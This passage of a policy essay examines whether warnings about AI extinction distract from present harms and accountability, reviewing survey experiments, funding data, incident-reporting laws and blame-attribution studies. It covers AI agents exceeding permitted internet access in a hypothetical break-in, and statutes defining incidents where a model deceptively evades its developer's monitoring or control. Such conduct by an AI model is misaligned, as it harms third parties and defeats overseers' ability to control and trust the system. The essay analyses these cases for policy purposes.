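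These figures are also relevant to the idea of a finite pool of worry. In Study 3, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability for existential harm by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. A one-for-one trade-off would have lowered the rating for immediate harms by about 0.31 points, which is well outside the interval. The data are still consistent with a partial trade-off, in which each extra point for existential harm lowered the rating for immediate harms by a third of a point.

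Studies 2 and 3 differ on impact by 0.53 points, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in a hundred. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and everyone in that study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas participants in Study 3 rated them all. Either difference might have contributed to the gap. The most striking of many results also tends to shrink when a study is repeated. A weighted average of the two studies gives a fall of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points, on the edge of statistical significance. Study 3 deserves more trust than that average, because Hoes and Gilardi designed it as a replication and measured each kind of harm with more statements.

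The impact question is also hard to interpret. Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks and of benefits, which is surprising if they were picturing the end of humanity. Some may have found the scenario too far-fetched to rate, in which case the question did not measure perceived impact.

Five headlines are also a weak treatment. Most people had presumably seen warnings about AI by 2024, so the experiments tested the effect of a few more.

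### The title and the evidence

Hoes and Gilardi state in their title that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from AI's immediate harms, but write in their results that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. The second wording is more accurate because it allows for the fall in Study 2, and because the lack of a consistent effect does not prove that there is none.

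The firmer version of the finding has been repeated more widely. Hoes announced the result in a post as firmly as the paper's title does. Responding to that post in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Mowshowitz wrote that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

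The experiments, which drew on answers from 10,800 people, are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction causes a large, immediate fall in how seriously the average person takes present harms such as biased software. But the critics of 2026 are concerned with accountability, and the results that Hoes and Gilardi reported don't cover most of what matters to them.

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies, including whether participants supported a petition for responsible AI development, signed one, or supported particular AI policies. Participants also ranked risks by impact and by likelihood, and said how important other social problems were. The article's main text gives effects only for capability, likelihood and impact. The rankings would be especially useful because, unlike the ratings, they measure priority. Hoes and Gilardi have published their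 data, so other researchers can examine these outcomes.

Participants rated what AI might do, but none of the 19 outcomes was a judgement about blame, such as which company or manager should answer for it. The immediate risks were also broad social problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. A reader may still think AI spreads misinformation but have lost interest in whether OpenAI's staff ignored an alert on June 27.

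The experiments also did not track attention over time. Participants answered just after reading, when the survey itself had presented both kinds of risk. Outside a study, people who read an article about extinction are not usually asked about discrimination afterward.

The studies also did not include officials, journalists or foundation staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats the result as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals. It leaves open whether catastrophic-risk framing affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise or the attention of regulators. That reading is fair, because legislators with time for only one hearing have to choose a subject, while survey participants can rate all three kinds of outcome.

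A better test for accountability would give four groups of readers different versions of a news article about a break-in: one describing the ignored alerts, one warning of extinction, one doing both and one doing neither. Researchers would then ask who should answer for the break-in and whether the government should investigate. Comparing the group that read only the warning with the group that read neither would show whether the warning displaced concern that readers already had. Comparing the group that read both with the group that read only about the alerts would show whether the warning weakened the effect of describing them. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Genschel and colleagues had all four groups.

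### From concern to trust and action

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a longer warning and did ask about responsibility. They were mainly studying whether describing AI in human terms affects public perceptions, and added a "Doomsday" group to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. The 97 Americans in this group read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, and answered questions before and afterwards.

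Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The data fit a more negative view of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a fall in confidence in AI safety testing 37 times better. For the responsibility of an AI system's developer or deployer, the data fit no change about three times better than a change. This is moderate evidence that the warnings did not move blame away from companies.

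The fall in confidence could help or hurt accountability. People who doubt that testing works may demand to see a company's test records, or they may decide that no amount of care could have prevented an escape. Nguyen and colleagues fear the second reaction because it would support a company's defence that the event was unforeseeable.

The study's design limits what one can conclude. Hou and colleagues tested for change within the Doomsday group but did not compare that group with the people who had read neutral articles. For responsibility and safety testing, they also asked different questions before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the difference in questions might explain some of the change. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible, with no ties, so the results cannot show whether they held all three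 less responsible than before.

Accountability also depends on whether concerned people act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The study was about jobs rather than extinction. Participants read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, or read no statement. They then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions.

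The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points but did not significantly change willingness to sign any of the petitions. The balanced statement, which combined the hopes and the fears, raised demand for intervention by 4 points and lowered willingness to sign a petition by 3.5 points. Most of that drop came from the petition in favour of AI, not from the fall in support for the petition to protect workers, so this may not be a case of a mixed message discouraging action.

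About 43 per cent of participants said in the survey that they intended to sign, but only around 3 per cent did so on the website. Battiston and colleagues also questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in the policies they wanted. Events in between, including Donald Trump's election, meant that the follow-up could not isolate how quickly the effect of one statement fades. The result is still a reason for caution about any experiment that measures opinions minutes after a message. A single warning about extinction may have no remaining effect by the time a committee votes, but thousands of warnings over several years might have an effect that no survey session can reproduce.

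*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) directly compares AI risks. The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public with AI risks, worked with staff from two other organisations to test 18 messages on 1,063 Americans.

They consider extinction a real danger and want governments to regulate AI, so they were looking for the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

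There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so the results also depend heavily on wording. One message about an AI therapist who made a user doubt reality lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

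Because participants had to choose between messages, the test cannot show whether hearing about extinction makes anyone less willing to act on jobs. It also measured which messages people found compelling, without asking them to sign anything. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely made a connection between political action and the danger to their own work.

Even so, the result weakens the simplest version of the distraction argument. If most people find warnings about extinction less compelling than warnings about their jobs and children, the extinction warnings are unlikely to draw public attention away from present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that people who worry about extinction campaign on jobs and children instead, in the hope that public pressure will produce rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. Such a campaign would bring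 more attention to some present harms, but it might not improve accountability after a break-in, because none of the six themes was about a company's failure to act on its own warnings.

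## Attention, money and law for present AI harms since 2023

Most of Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that individual readers can fear extinction and still take present harms seriously, but concern about extinction might still lead foundations and governments to do less about those harms. Testing this requires looking at totals, such as the grants that foundations made and the laws that legislatures passed. Erich Grunewald looked at such totals in late 2023, in the review that Swoboda and colleagues cite. He works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to people who worry about extinction than to those who concentrate on present harms.

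### Searches, followers and grants

Grunewald compared the months before and after the spring of 2023, when the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement made existential risk prominent. He used Google search data for four subjects, such as algorithmic bias and copyright, and for ten critics and organisations that he associates with present harms. Searches rose for 11 of these 14 topics and fell for three. Interest in AI ethics rose by 1.0 standard deviations, a unit based on how much searches for a topic normally vary, and interest in copyright rose by 1.3. The largest fall, 0.5, was for lethal autonomous weapons.

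Searches can rise despite some crowding out, so Grunewald also used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. He found no clear effect for ten topics. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. It went with a fall of 0.1 for AI ethics and 0.3 for copyright. Searches for copyright grew a good deal in 2023, but if the model is right, they would have grown more without the talk of extinction.

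Grunewald accepts that this evidence is weak because the model leaves out other things that might have affected both kinds of search. He also thinks the copyright figure means little, since people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. With 14 topics, there is also about an even chance that at least one result will look significant by accident. Still, both clear rises were in searches for critics, and both clear falls were in searches for subjects. That would make sense if reporters quoted Bender in stories about extinction and readers then looked her up without learning anything about copyright. Searches for algorithmic bias do not fit this explanation, because they seemed to rise slightly with interest in existential risk.

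Critics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring, with sudden jumps for Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. Some new followers may have been drawn by the argument about extinction and kept following for the posts about bias, but follower counts don't show how many.

These figures measure what readers were curious about, not what the news covered. Critics who care about accountability fear that reporters will stop pursuing companies' failures. Counting articles by subject would test that fear more directly, although an article in which Bender answers an extinction warning would be hard to classify.

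Grunewald found no sign that organisations working on present harms had more trouble raising money. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and another $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That was an increase from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. Its grants to DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would spend more than $200 million on present harms, but they gave no timetable.

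Grant decisions can take many months, so Ford's staff may have decided on the August funding before the extinction statement. Later commitments are more informative. In October 2025 Ford, the MacArthur Foundation and eight other funders launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to address AI's effects on areas such as jobs, education and democracy. A pledge of that size strongly suggests that these foundations had not lost interest in present harms.

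These foundations had supported such work for years, however, and were probably the least likely to abandon it. Thorstad's complaint is about other funders, who decide to support "AI safety" and end up paying for research on extinction. Grants from Ford and MacArthur are not evidence of what those funders would have supported if the term had kept a broader meaning.

### An executive order and a summit

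Official agendas have been more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risk. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and other present harms, though introducing a bill takes much less legislative time than passing one. President Trump revoked the whole executive order in January 2025, including its provisions on both present harms and catastrophic risk.

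At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. Grunewald regards this as some evidence of crowding out but gives it less weight than the executive order. The organisers had said beforehand that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, which they thought existing international processes and national rules could best address.

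Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, by contrast, argue that such agendas leave documented harms less visible. The summit is better evidence for this view than the executive order. Officials drafting an order can add a section on bias without removing one on biological weapons, but the organisers of a two-day meeting have to leave something out. Crowding out is therefore more likely on a summit's programme, or in a committee's schedule of hearings, than in a long policy document. The summit's organisers were probably right that national governments are better placed to deal with biased hiring software, but moving a subject to a less prominent forum can also make it less visible.

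### What companies have to report

A law can crowd out attention to present harms by defining reportable incidents narrowly. If companies must report only incidents above some catastrophic level, officials may never learn of the smaller ones. The main laws to examine are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers the most advanced models.

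California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, depends on a definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI policy documents, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a powerful model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

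Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

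New York's legislators adopted the same list almost word for word in the final RAISE Act (text from the New York State Senate). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European rules cover much smaller harms. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, and an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to comply and sets deadlines for reporting each kind of harm (Future of Life Institute,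 *Safety & Security Chapter*).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest physical harm that counts | Bodily injury, if it results from loss of control or from access to model weights | Same as California | Serious harm to one person's health |
| Harm to property | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | "Serious" harm, with no fixed sum |
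| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" under the act; 2 to 15 days under the code |
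| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the code's timetable |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California and New York, every developer above the computing threshold has to report, but the penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Europe's computing threshold is a tenth as high, but the experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. All three systems therefore apply to a small group of powerful companies. They differ mainly in how much harm must occur before a company has to tell the authorities.

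### A breach that kills nobody

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue is testing agents built on one of its most powerful models. Staff see an alert about forbidden internet access and let the test continue. Two weeks later, the agents break into another firm's network and copy thousands of login credentials. The other firm spends $5 million on repairs, and nobody is hurt.

In California the company would probably have nothing to report under SB 53. The agents did not take any model weights, nobody was injured, and the damage is 0.5 per cent of the $1 billion threshold. A collapse in the other firm's share price would not count towards the threshold, because the statute excludes lost equity value. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but this one did far too little damage to qualify.

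Deception is the remaining possibility. The company would have 15 days to report if the agents had hidden their activity from its monitors in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. It might reply that the evaluation was designed to produce such behaviour, although a test of hacking ability is not obviously a test of deception.

The duty to report depends on how much harm followed and what the model did, so the ignored alert does not affect it. Officials applying the definition would therefore have to study the model's behaviour before the staff's, the order of inquiry that Nguyen and colleagues object to. But SB 53 also gives the company a reason to avoid rogue-agent framing, because describing its agents as deceptive makes a duty to report more likely, while blaming a careless engineer does not.

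The result in New York would be the same, but a company with an incident to report would have 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. That period can start as soon as the company has enough information to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it couldn't wait for an internal investigation to end. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed the 15 days and that legislative leaders obtained the shorter deadline. The RAISE Act also leaves a large developer free to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. In the example, the company might claim that the factor was an unforeseeable change in the model's behaviour.

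The European code comes closest to covering the example. A company that follows it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody died and the company has only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach. The company could still dispute whether the breach was serious, because the code's timetable sets no minimum number of victims or amount of loss.

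The company could also point out that the code is voluntary and that, where the AI Act defines a term, the act's definition prevails. The act's definition of a serious incident does not specifically mention cybersecurity breaches, so the theft of credentials would have to qualify on another ground, such as serious harm to property or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, which might include data-protection law. The act also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release, so the company might escape the duty if its agents ran on an unreleased model. By contrast, California's and New York's reporting systems expressly cover incidents arising from a developer's internal use of a model.

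The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle these questions. It applies only to a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. That duty appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* lists its deadlines as 15 days in most cases, 10 if someone may have died and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Agents on a hacking test would not normally fall into the act's high-risk category, which covers uses such as hiring and medical devices.

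If the company had to report and failed to, a first violation would cost it at most $1 million in either state. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine could reach 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million. The Commission can impose such a fine if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so the Commission would have to consider how the company's staff behaved.

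### What officials would learn about the alert

A company can report an incident to the authorities without telling them much about an operational lapse. California's and New York's reporting forms must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company in the example could truthfully complete one without mentioning the alert. The European code requires an account of the events that led to the incident and, in the final report, a root cause analysis, including any failure of the company's safeguards. An official who read these would be much more likely to find the decision to continue the test.

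Journalists would have trouble finding it in any of these reports. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws, and the EU's confidentiality rules apply to information that companies submit under Article 55. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary from 2027, and New York's new AI office must do so from 2028, but the incident information will be anonymous and combined, so a newspaper could learn how many critical safety incidents occurred but not which company had ignored an alert.

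The two state laws do provide another way to hold a company accountable for the alert itself. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will evade their oversight. Failing to follow this framework is a violation even if no reportable incident occurs. If the company in the example had promised in its framework to suspend a test after such an alert, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty because staff continued the test.

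SB 53 also protects some of the people who might reveal the broken promise. If an employee responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents reports a violation to the attorney general, the developer may not retaliate. The statute uses a wider definition of an incident to determine which employees qualify, so unauthorised access to model weights counts even if it only damages property. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

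A weakness of this approach is that companies write their own frameworks. If a company promises only to "review alerts appropriately", the attorney general has little to enforce. New York's wording may help, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires only a description of their approach. In both states, a law about catastrophe could lead to a penalty for an ordinary lapse, but only if the lapse broke a clear promise the company had made.

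### Whether the threshold displaced a broader law

A narrow reporting duty doesn't necessarily crowd anything out. California had no general duty to report AI incidents before SB 53, and the duties in both states add to those under other laws. Ordinary data-breach laws would still apply to the stolen credentials, but they generally require the company that held the data to notify the people affected, and that company is the victim of the break-in in the example.

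The high threshold crowded out reports of smaller incidents if legislators would otherwise have passed a broader law. New York offers the closest comparison. Under an earlier New York State Senate version of the bill, a safety incident needed only to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the first item on its list of qualifying incidents concerned models that acted autonomously. Agents that broke into another company during a test might well have met that standard, even with no deaths and modest losses. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original penalties were also ten times as high, at up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

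But the earlier bill was also about catastrophic risk. Its drafters treated a small incident as a possible warning of a large one, as aviation regulators treat a near miss. Catastrophic-risk framing can therefore justify a low threshold for reporting. The higher threshold came out of negotiations in which Hochul sought to bring New York's law closer to California's and legislators resisted what they saw as a significant weakening. There is no sign that legislators gave up a law on present harms to get one on catastrophe.

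### Laws and lawsuits on present harms

Most state AI legislation has little to do with catastrophe. In *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and bills, which focus on problems such as bias and discrimination. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, reported in October 2025 that some states were considering bills on the most powerful models, while others were working on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

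In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the state's first major bill on catastrophic AI risk. A year later he signed SB 53, another catastrophic-risk bill, and two weeks after that he signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Passing SB 53 did not prevent a law on a present harm from passing in the same session. Two years are not much evidence, and legislators might have written a stronger chatbot law if they had not spent time on SB 53. But SB 243 is stronger than SB 53 in one respect, because people injured by a violation can sue the company, while only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53 for an unreported incident.

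The EU has delayed some protections against present AI harms, though rules on extinction do not seem to have been the cause. Its amending law, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026. The law bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, but postpones the duties on high-risk systems, which are meant to protect people from unfair or unsafe automated decisions. It also simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. The postponement looks like part of an effort to reduce the regulatory burden, since delaying rules on hiring software did not make the rules on catastrophic risk stricter.

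Supporters of state laws on chatbot safety and supporters of state laws on reporting catastrophic incidents also face some of the same opposition. In late 2025 the White House issued an executive order that, according to IAPP, seeks to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding.

In the American states, the numbers of bills on catastrophic risk and on present harms rose together. This is evidence against a large trade-off between them, but it doesn't show that one helped the other. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots during these years, which gave legislators reasons to pass both. The number of laws also doesn't measure how much effort officials put into enforcing each one.

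Enforcement on present harms has become more visible too. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida did. They accuse the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. They also allege that the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave harmful medical advice, and helped or failed to dissuade people who talked of suicide or violence. OpenAI points to protections for younger users that it calls "industry-leading" and says it wants to work with the states on policy. More than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms are also under way.

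Warnings about losing control of AI were prominent when the attorneys general filed their suit, but they did not stop the attorneys general from focusing on what OpenAI had told its customers. The attorneys general also did not have to show that 50 people had died or that losses had passed $1 billion. The suit has not yet produced a remedy, however, and OpenAI may win.

The break-in in the example fits neither kind of law well. The victim is another business rather than a child using a chatbot, and the damage is far smaller than what SB 53 and the RAISE Act are meant to prevent. An official who wanted to know why staff let the test continue would have to rely on a promise in the company's framework, or on general computer security and consumer protection laws.

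## Blame: who is held responsible when a machine is said to have acted

Even when a law covers a lapse, someone has to decide who is responsible for it. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr argues that the more people treat AI systems as human, the more easily the systems' creators can dodge responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar complaint about talk of rogue agents. Both arguments apply regardless of how much harm the machine did.

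### How much harm, and by whom

When people describe a danger from AI, the size of the harm and who is to blame for it are separate choices. They can blame a company for a huge harm or a machine for a small one. People who argue about whether catastrophic risk distracts from everyday AI failures often treat the two choices as one.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, named both a huge harm and the machine that could cause it when he wrote in 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The remark appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

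Leaders at Stanford Medical Center blamed a machine for a much smaller harm. In 2020 they offered early COVID-19 vaccine doses to only seven of more than 1,300 resident doctors, many of whom were treating patients on the front line, while some administrators and remote workers made the list. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) recounts that the leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". This explanation only partly resembles rogue-agent framing, because they didn't claim that the algorithm had escaped anyone's control, but it also drew attention to a machine and away from the people who had approved the list.

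Some people blame companies for harm to individuals. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes lawsuits against chatbot makers by the families of two American teenagers who died by suicide after becoming dependent on the companies' chatbots.

| | A machine is named as the cause | A company is named as the cause |
|---|---|---|
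| Mass death, loss of human control or extinction | Hubinger's warning that AI could kill everyone | The November 2026 statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build AI that could escape human control |
| Harm to particular people or organisations | Stanford's leaders blaming "very complex algorithms" for an unfair vaccine list | Families suing chatbot companies over the deaths of two teenagers |

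The critics of 2023 mostly objected to remarks in the top row of this table, regardless of who was blamed. Nguyen and colleagues object to those in the left-hand column, even when the harm is small. Both objections may often apply to the same remark, because someone warning of a future catastrophe can seldom say which company will cause it.

### A warning of catastrophe that accuses a company

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The 2023 statement named no company, and Anthropic's chief executive was among its signatories. Signatories of the new statement say Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and conclude that it is "not a safe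 AI company".

The signatories include people on opposite sides of the distraction debate, who can evidently agree to criticise a company even though they disagree about whether AI will kill everyone. Hendrycks, Price and McKibben signed, as did Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the futurist ideologies behind many warnings of extinction. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also lists the founder of a movement that wants AI development to go faster. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

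The text mentions loss of control but not extinction. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, raised extinction when he explained why he signed. He accused Anthropic's executives of warning in public that self-improving AI could end humanity within a decade while telling prospective investors that the same technology was a competitive advantage. The institute also listed specific decisions, such as Anthropic's 2026 withdrawal of its promises to pause unsafe development. The extinction warning makes the company look worse in this argument, because executives who believe a technology might kill everyone have less excuse for hurrying to build it.

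But accusing a company of recklessness is only a small part of operational accountability. The signatories identify no manager, incident or ignored alert, and the only remedy they propose is for people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". The day after they published the statement, Anthropic began the largest initial public offering on record, which raised more than $81 billion. Nobody can say what investors would have paid without the statement.

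### Two targets after a ferry disaster

Critics of rogue-agent framing assume that attention to one culprit takes attention away from another. The closest test of this assumption came after the ferry Sewol capsized off South Korea on April 16, 2014. More than 300 people died, most of them high school students on a trip. Passengers had been told to stay where they were, and they waited for about two and a half hours while the coast guard failed to enter the ship. South Koreans were furious with President Park Geun-hye's government. Police then began a nationwide hunt for the ferry's owner, Yu Byung-eun, and newspapers published revelations about his religious group. Some politicians and campaigners suspected the government of using him as a scapegoat.

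Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, collected about 784,000 online news articles and 8.4 million tweets that mentioned the ferry during the 122 days after the sinking. They searched these for references to the government and to Yu, then tested whether the government got less coverage on days when Yu got more, after allowing for the day of the week and longer trends.

In every medium examined, more coverage of Yu went with less coverage of the government. For online news as a whole, the standardised coefficient, β, was −0.29, meaning that when coverage of Yu was one standard deviation higher, coverage of the government was 0.29 standard deviations lower. In the four newspapers studied separately, β ranged from −0.28 to −0.42. It was −0.36 on Twitter and −0.25 on blogs.

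The coefficients were −0.38 and −0.42 for the two liberal newspapers, which had political reasons to keep attacking a conservative president, and −0.28 and −0.37 for the two conservative ones. If friendly editors had been protecting the president, the pattern should have been stronger in the conservative papers. In the German immunity cases, by contrast, newspapers did protect politicians they favoured.

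The Twitter result is also surprising, because a social network has no shortage of space. Jang and Park suggest that the limit was people's capacity for attention. They found that news about Yu helped predict how much people would tweet about him over the following week, but there was no such link in either direction for the government. Twitter users already had plenty to say about the president, but they seem to have relied on the news to identify Yu as a new culprit.

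The study counts mentions rather than blame, so an article defending the rescue effort counts as attention to the government, the same as one condemning it. It also shows an association but does not establish a cause. For example, coverage of Yu rose sharply when police found him dead, and that news might have happened to arrive during a lull in criticism of the government.

Jang and Park describe their measure as the daily volume of articles, but their chart shows proportions, so it is also unclear which their calculations used. If they used proportions, extra stories about the manhunt could have produced the result even if editors dropped no stories about the president.

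Jang and Park couldn't establish whether the government had deliberately directed attention towards Yu. They also left out the captain and 14 crew members, who received prison sentences of up to life. Any protection the manhunt gave the president didn't last, since Jang and Park link the disaster to her later impeachment.

For AI incidents, the study suggests that issues can compete within a single story as well as between stories. Yu was mostly linked to the condition of the ship and the government to the failed rescue, so a reader could reasonably have blamed both. A reader could likewise blame both an agent that breaks into a network and a manager who lets the test continue. The AI case is more worrying because police could arrest Yu and a court could try him, but nobody can make an AI agent answer for anything or pay for the damage.

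### Accidents and preventable failures

Jang and Park use Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory to explain why a government might welcome such a shift. According to the theory, the more responsible people think an organisation is for a crisis, the more its reputation suffers.

The theory sorts crises into three groups. The victim group includes natural disasters, false rumours and product tampering, for which people hardly blame the organisation. The accidental group includes technical errors, which also do the organisation limited damage. The preventable group includes human error and misconduct, which do it the most damage. The Korean government therefore had a reason to prefer discussion of why the ship sank, which people could blame on technical faults or on Yu, over discussion of the rescue.

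An AI company has a similar reason to describe a break-in as a technical failure that nobody could have foreseen. Evidence that staff saw an alert and continued anyway would move the event from the accidental group to the preventable one. Talk of rogue agents helps the company as long as it makes the event seem like an accident.

If a company's executives have warned for years that AI agents might escape control, they can't easily claim that an escape took them by surprise, because an investigator could quote their own speeches. Catastrophic-risk framing before an incident could therefore make it harder for the company to avoid blame, even though describing the AI as a rogue agent afterward could make it easier.

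The theory is about reputation, and a regulator can fine a company that the public still likes. Jang and Park used the theory to interpret their results but did not test it.

### Does a humanlike machine protect its maker?

Several experiments have tested whether people blame a company less when its AI seems humanlike or autonomous. Joo ran three, and the results depended on how the question was asked.

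In the first study, 180 people read about incidents based on real events and divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8 per cent to the AI and 35 per cent to the company. People who thought the AI had more of a mind assigned more responsibility to it and less to the company, but other differences between participants could explain this correlation.

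In Joo's third study, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Some, chosen at random, read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. They gave the company 23 per cent of the responsibility and the AI 10 per cent. People who read a plain description gave the company 29 per cent and the AI 6 per cent.

Joo used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-sided tests, the P values for both changes would be about 0.09, above the 0.05 threshold. The company, its AI management team and the programmer together still received 79 per cent of the responsibility in the Tony version, down from 83 per cent. Most of the responsibility that the company lost went to the programmer and the AI.

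In the second study, 163 people rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7, so they could blame everyone. Describing the AI in humanlike terms raised its score from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's score also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, though this change was not statistically significant (P = 0.08), so there was no sign that people blamed the company less because they blamed the AI more.

Officials do not always have to divide blame. A regulator deciding whether to fine a company can judge its conduct without assigning the machine a share. A legislative committee with one afternoon for questions may have to divide something closer to Joo's fixed total of blame.

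The effects of subtler changes in wording are even less clear. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes an experiment in which 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a system that had recommended a dangerous cure for a cold. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error", while the wording of the other presented it as the company's instrument.

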